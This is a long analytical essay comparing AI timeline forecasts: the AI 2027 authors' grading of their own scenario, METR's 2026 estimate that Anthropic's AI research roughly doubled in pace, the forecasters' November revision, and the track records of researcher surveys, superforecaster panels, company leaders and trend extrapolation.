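In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues changed their method more than their dates, adding forecasts based on coding speed-up and revenue. The medians in the table don't show how unsure the forecasters were. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their colleague Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and his range ended in 2050.

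### How the forecasters graded their own scenario

*AI 2027* made dozens of specific predictions, which gave the project another way to check its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved at half its speed. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI was valued at that level in October, after about six months, so its pace was about a third of the predicted one.

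| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80 per cent time horizon | two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| AI research speed-up | rising through 2025 | far behind |

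The time horizon has two grades because the graph that the project originally shared contained an error. Progress was a third slower than the curve in that graph, but on schedule compared with a central run of the model the graph was supposed to show.

The research speed-up was behind forecast because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They later lowered that estimate, and their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the start of the year.

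Averaged by category, the quantities moved at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as 65 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84, but the two forecasters thought this a worse guide. The step from pace to date is a division. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication, and at 65 per cent of the pace that takes:

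*21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027*

By the same calculation, superintelligence would come in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise may be because the new grading left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. Kokotajlo treated the result as a fourth method alongside the model's three and moved his date one month earlier. The forecasters considered their prediction of public awareness of AI, as measured by one survey, their biggest error. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario's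 gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models looked roughly right.

An average over revenue, valuations, chips and opinion polls is an odd way to track progress towards an intelligence explosion. Of the quantities on the list, only the research speed-up measures the feedback that is supposed to cause one, and in August its pace was still far below that of most of the others.

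### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the best outside evidence so far on that quantity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

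METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so its points don't match Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR found a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, as 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports:

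*29 / 15 ≈ 1.9*

The 95 per cent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make the comparison unfair.

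Epoch AI's public index provides a rough check from outside the company. Anthropic's best score on it rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, or about 27 points a year. This is surprisingly close to METR's estimate, but it rests on two scores, each uncertain by several points. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, in the spring, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

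METR is more tentative about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. This is consistent with Nostalgebraist's explanation from an earlier section, that Anthropic sped up when it adopted large-scale training for reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

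Outsiders can't check either finding. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the grounds for ruling out compute. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This motive is believable, but readers can see only one index and must rely on METR's account for the rest.

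METR's assessment carries some weight because it had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. In November, METR also reviewed the August risk report, in which Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x, and that METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it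 plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Twice the progress requires far more than twice the research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.)

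Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally adds 1 unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from 2 to 4 and training runs still add 1, algorithms must add 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms had initially supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the simple formula Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

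*pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)*

With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace for months takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as if each had ten working days for every day that passes, which is worth more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

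Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, up from 4 in April. Many outsiders had dismissed the April figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely, but said that anyone who believed it should expect radically shorter timelines. If METR and Cotra are right, the employees were exaggerating less than the sceptics assumed. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's formula is simple and its result is sensitive to the overall pace assumed. With a pace of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast in the even split above, which would require only about 3.2 times the labour at the start.

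### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Such a system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task and could automate all white-collar work. It would meet a strict definition of AGI but fall short of superintelligence, which has to be far better than the experts.

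This was Lifland's largest change so far. In August he had given an Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027. In November he thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

The forecasters first worked out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. They put it at 1.7 times the historical pace, which fits METR's central figures:

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

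They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own August model had not predicted this. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4 per cent.

How bad the miss was depends on figures that METR itself calls uncertain:

| Pace compared with the past | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
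|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |

According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His forecast was about right for the all-developer figure. A forecaster who trusted the August model would have taken its 4 per cent as a reason to suspect that METR's estimate was somewhat high, and settled on a number in between. Lifland and colleagues instead accepted METR's central estimate, which makes sense only if they trust the report much more than they trusted their own model.

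They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising effect of each index point on the research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
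| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | sometime in 2027, if software alone can cause a runaway |
| The August model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July if the forecasters fix its inputs at their best guesses and September if they allow for uncertainty. The method based on index points gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. The three extrapolations from research taste, Anthropic's automation levels and staff reports leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the staff reports could be too optimistic.

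Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the six methods aren't independent. Anthropic supplied the automation levels and the staff reports, and METR's estimate of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's data. If something about Anthropic's tests or recent training makes its progress look faster than it is, several of the dates will be too early. The automation levels and the staff reports, which rely less on METR's estimate, give the later dates of late 2027 and mid-2028.

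### A forecast from the runs that fit

The date of February 2027 comes from a selected subset of the model's runs. The model runs many times, each time with different settings drawn from ranges its authors consider plausible. Lifland and colleagues kept the August ranges and selected the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Fewer than 40 out of 1,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version would have reached that level.

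This is a standard statistical method, and it works well when the true values lie within the ranges, because the runs that fit the evidence are then the ones with the right settings. But a model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may have the wrong structure. In that case the surviving runs match November for the wrong reasons, and there are no particular grounds for trusting their forecasts for next year.

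The survivors share a feature that others can check. In the median one, AI had already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. A little evidence for this comes from preliminary P-Zero Research results, which Halstead cited in August. They put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research taste, at least in tasks with verifiable answers. The models' poor results on more open-ended work, described in earlier sections, are evidence against it.

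The forecast became less extreme when the forecasters also required runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. SAR came later because the speed-up in those runs had been growing more slowly than in the typical run that passed the first match. The date is fragile, since adding one earlier data point moved it, and no outsider had measured the speed-up in May.

Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model, including its settings and structure, but said they couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also wrote that they had rushed the post and that it might contain mistakes, though they doubted any would change the main result. So the new dates come partly from a model that failed for reasons its builders haven't yet identified.

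Their case for acting on it anyway is stronger than it looks from the filtered model. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives SAR by the end of 2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's old median. That projection doesn't need the August model, but it does depend on METR's estimate, which the forecasters name as the biggest single influence on them.

### The sceptics' reading

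Mowshowitz objects to the timing of the update as much as to its size. AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for its own acceleration. He thinks forecasters who updated only after METR's report had been ignoring good evidence, and that some of them have now updated too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in when things happen.

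A more basic reason for doubt is that most of the tests behind AECI have clear goals and answers that a program can check, and AI has improved fastest on this kind of work. Lorica warns that the finding may not carry over to messier work. Even if scores on such tests are rising twice as fast, the judgement that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs could be speeding up much less. Gregory Lewis's objection to comparing steps on these scales also applies, since "twice as fast" is only accurate if a point gained in 2026 is the same size as one gained in 2024.

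The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. If the industry does slow down and SAR does not appear, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong.

The speed-up itself can be tested sooner. If the part above 1 grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November and keeps multiplying at the same rate, progress will be about 3.5 times as fast with AI by May 2027. If it instead grows by the same amount every six months, the figure will be 2.2. METR could tell these results apart if a company gives it access again and lets it publish its findings.

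## How surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders compare

Most people who forecast when AGI or superintelligence will arrive choose a year or a probability by judgment, without a model. Their record is a natural baseline for the models in the earlier sections, since there is little point in building a model that predicts worse than a well-informed person. But most of these forecasts can't be checked for years, so any comparison has to rely on indirect tests.

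### Testing a forecast before it is due

As with the models, we can check the same people's near-term predictions, but this may not help much in judging their long-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a large 2022 tournament, correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100 were close to zero.

The other test is whether a forecaster's probability for a fixed year keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2035. She thinks there is a one in four chance that next year's models will impress her enough to raise this to 70 per cent. Otherwise she will lower it to 30:

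*0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%*

A consistent forecaster's present forecast equals the average of her possible future ones. If she expected her future forecasts to average 50 per cent, she would already have a reason to say 50 per cent today. So she can't know in advance which way her next revision will go.

This works only if the year stays fixed. Suppose someone always says that AGI has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. In 2010 they give a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. In 2020 they give a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and therefore a lower chance by 2030. Anyone who knew their habit could have predicted that their probability for 2030 would fall.

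A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove a bias, though. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10 per cent chance, her figure has to rise to 100. We need many independent events to detect a bias, but forecasts about AI mostly depend on the same underlying progress, so a dozen of them moving together may be little better as evidence than one.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

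In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of 95 dated predictions made since 1950, they found that over a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom cite a later version of this work to warn that such predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. If the same people had kept postponing their dates, they would have failed the fixed-year test.

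Polls fit the joke less well. Müller and Bostrom reprint a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists in which the most popular answer was "more than 50 years". At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". People who volunteer a date for publication probably think it is close enough to be interesting, so a collection of published dates leaves out many of the doubters.

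Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a claim people still repeat. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their public data didn't record who was an expert, and traced the result to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The correction removes their evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't affect the clustering.

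### What AI researchers expected

The results of Müller and Bostrom's poll depended heavily on who answered. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Of those who had attended conferences on AGI, 65 per cent replied, and their median date for a machine that could do most human professions was 2040. Only 29 per cent of the hundred most-cited AI authors replied, and their median was 2050. Conference attendees gave 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the overall median was also 2040.

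AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them about a stricter milestone, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (most professions) | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (every task) | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
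| AI Impacts, 2022 (every task) | about 700 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (every task) | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. According to AI Impacts, most of the questions stayed the same, but the organisers expanded the survey from two conferences to six, so part of the change could come from asking different people.

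When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the same researchers gave a median of 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the task and occupation medians to the time employers would need to adopt the machines. But the definitions in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* don't mention adoption, and they count an occupation once machines could do it better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, so the two medians can't both be right.

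Sarma and colleagues say that the framing of the question can move the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range instead of a median. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty better than the single date of 2047, but it is too wide to help anyone plan.

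Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as a strong signal. On some definitions of AGI used by the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait fell from fifty years to five. The agreement is weaker evidence if the forecasters were all reacting to the same few products, but it still suggests that earlier forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress. The next revision may not be towards an earlier date. The AI Futures Project moved its model's date several years later in December 2025, then earlier again.

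The researchers' shorter-range predictions were fairly accurate at first. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked them about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts, found six that were too early and six that were too late, and judged the experts about right overall.

### The unsolved mathematics problems

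Their forecasts for mathematics were far too slow. In October 2023 the median researcher expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top journal, and 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than a thousand researchers. The median for the open problem had moved to about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

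In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take about thirty years to solve the forced Navier–Stokes problem. AI solved it 21 months later, in September 2026. The forecast had also been getting worse, since it had moved four years further into the future.

| Who | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Even chance by about 2054 |
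| Experts on the LEAP panel | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| *First solution* | | *September 2026* |

The two surveys are hard to judge from their medians alone, because an event should arrive before a good forecaster's median half the time. Arriving 28 years early is stronger evidence of a bad forecast, but a respondent whose median was 2054 could still have given 2026 a reasonable chance. The panel's forecast is easier to assess because it gives a probability for a specific date. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports a one in five chance by 2030, which is a moderate error. The panel's question was also easier to satisfy, because AI only had to give substantial help with a solution.

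Mathematicians were also surprised when OpenAI released its solutions to a long list of open problems on 6 October. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses from the field, Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said that the time to panic was when Millennium problems were solved. He complains that people now dismiss each such achievement once it happens and name a harder one.

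Todd says he was wrong because he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The same assumption probably misled many others. It can't be determined from the surveys whether it also distorts their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which depend on many abilities besides mathematics.

### Superforecasters, experts and the public

The AI researchers who answer surveys know the subject but may have no skill at forecasting. Forecasting tournaments also include superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a tournament sponsored by US intelligence.

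The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, who debated one another and then made forecasts on 172 questions. Of these questions, 38 can now be scored, including four about AI tests. Three concern benchmarks that language models passed faster than expected: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth concerns a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

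| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each column gives the probability of all four results if they were independent. That probability is about 0.2 per cent for the experts and 0.003 per cent for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The real ratio is much smaller because the results weren't independent, since a single surprise about language models would raise all the scores together. Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were more so.

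Yet the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The superforecasters' caution helped them on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Expecting technology to progress slowly is useful on most subjects, but AI has recently been an exception. The educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse than either group.

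The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, launched a monthly panel called LEAP in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and over a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

One early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of maths problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The best score at the time was 19 per cent. The median expert expected 75 per cent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. Todd reports a score of 94 per cent by September 2026. A quarter of the experts thought the benchmark would be nearly solved by 2030, but even they may have expected it to take longer than it did.

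The panel expected much slower progress than company leaders did. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would look most like a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. They gave 28 per cent to a "slow" scenario. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers. Anyone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, so the answers may overstate how much progress the panel expected.

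LEAP also gives a cleaner fixed-year test than the surveys do, because the same people answer the same question again. Panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts hardly changed, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a level. The rise is small, and one pair of surveys can't show that it was predictable.

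In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on most of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20 per cent who would never see it, the panel's even-odds date is closer to 2057:

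*50% / 80% = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% date (2050) and the 75% date (2065)*

The superforecasters' conditional date was 2047. Both groups answered before the proofs of the autumn.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared these groups' forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public did worst in his ranking, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though not by much.

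He marked his own forecasts as well, most of them from the LEAP panel:

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, possibly on track |
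| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | possibly too high |

Other forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which has overestimated the pace of progress on most of its other measures, expected the largest company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

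Todd chose the questions, and his method favours his conclusion. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, as the FrontierMath forecasts were, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Counting only the errors visible so far will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates. Expired forecasts of superintelligence have the opposite bias, as the opening section explained.

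Scoring every forecast on a date fixed beforehand avoids this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey about the end of 2025 this way, and the forecasters look much better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. They expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the best system scored 72.6. On Cybench, a security test, their forecast was 20 points too low.

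The people who took that survey were probably following AI closely, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Still, their larger errors were all in the direction Todd describes. An older review by Open Philanthropy found the same pattern in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power. Todd is right about benchmarks, but he overstates how large and general the errors were.

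His ranking may not last either, since by spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts expected.

### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders have made the boldest forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before January 2029.

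Musk's first date has passed, and he was wrong. Of the five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September, four failed, including Musk's. The other three failures were Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was that AI would win the Olympiad gold medal.

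These five predictions were chosen for the attention they drew, so they are a poor sample. Still, three of the four that failed were about AI doing people's jobs, and the one that succeeded was about a test. Company leaders seem to have been better at predicting what their models could do than how quickly people would rely on them for work.

The tally also counts a near miss the same as a wild one. *2025 in AI predictions* marks a forecast by Aidan McLau as false. He gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and AI solved one nine months after his deadline. His forecast was far more useful than that of the researchers who said 2054, but yes-or-no grading can't mark theirs wrong for another 28 years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus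 called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd proposes correcting for this optimism by assuming that events will take up to three times as long as a leader predicts, so a forecast of six months becomes six to eighteen. The rule works for McLau, but Todd fitted it to events that had already happened. It is also very lenient with longer forecasts. Hinton made his five-year prediction about radiologists in 2016, so under this rule it couldn't be counted as wrong until 2031.

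Anthropic's forecast will soon provide a better test. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date, and doubts the forecast. Recent models may well meet the Nobel-level standard in mathematics. The case is much weaker in most other fields, as Epoch AI's tests of the best models on Epoch's own work suggest.

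Many forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks were right about the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. He had written that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Anyone who had inferred mass unemployment from the benchmark scores would have made a worse forecast than someone who ignored AI. LEAP's experts expect white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 per cent between 2025 and 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the recent trend continued.

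AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### Judgement against a straight line

Simple extrapolation did at least as well as people in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly or disasters that rarely happen, which favors mechanical rules.

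AI benchmarks are a harder test of forecasters because scores change fast. The best score on FrontierMath was 2 per cent in late 2024 and 19 per cent when LEAP asked experts about it in mid-2025. A straight line through these points reaches 75 per cent during 2027, which is about a year too late but closer than the median expert's forecast of 2030.

Time horizons allow a closer comparison. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The rows for the two trends start from that figure and apply METR's original doubling time and its January 2026 estimate for models since 2023:

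| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |

The experts' median for the end of 2026 matches the old seven-month trend, although METR had published the faster estimate three months earlier. They expected the eight-hour horizon to arrive later than either trend predicts. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, and they allowed up to four years for it, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The 4.5 to 7 hours implied by METR's November figure fits the faster trend.

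A forecaster still has to decide which trend to continue. Todd says nobody could tell early in 2025 whether the faster pace of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This was sensible, but it made his forecasts too low. He also misjudged low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard benchmark is a doubling, so the same amount of progress may later raise a score from 10 to 20 per cent rather than from 10 to 12. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

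Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extrapolate trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes about the subject, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete on social and political questions and might be the wrong tool. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

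The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were compared with past forecasts rather than with people forecasting at the same time. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. De Neufville reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places there in August.
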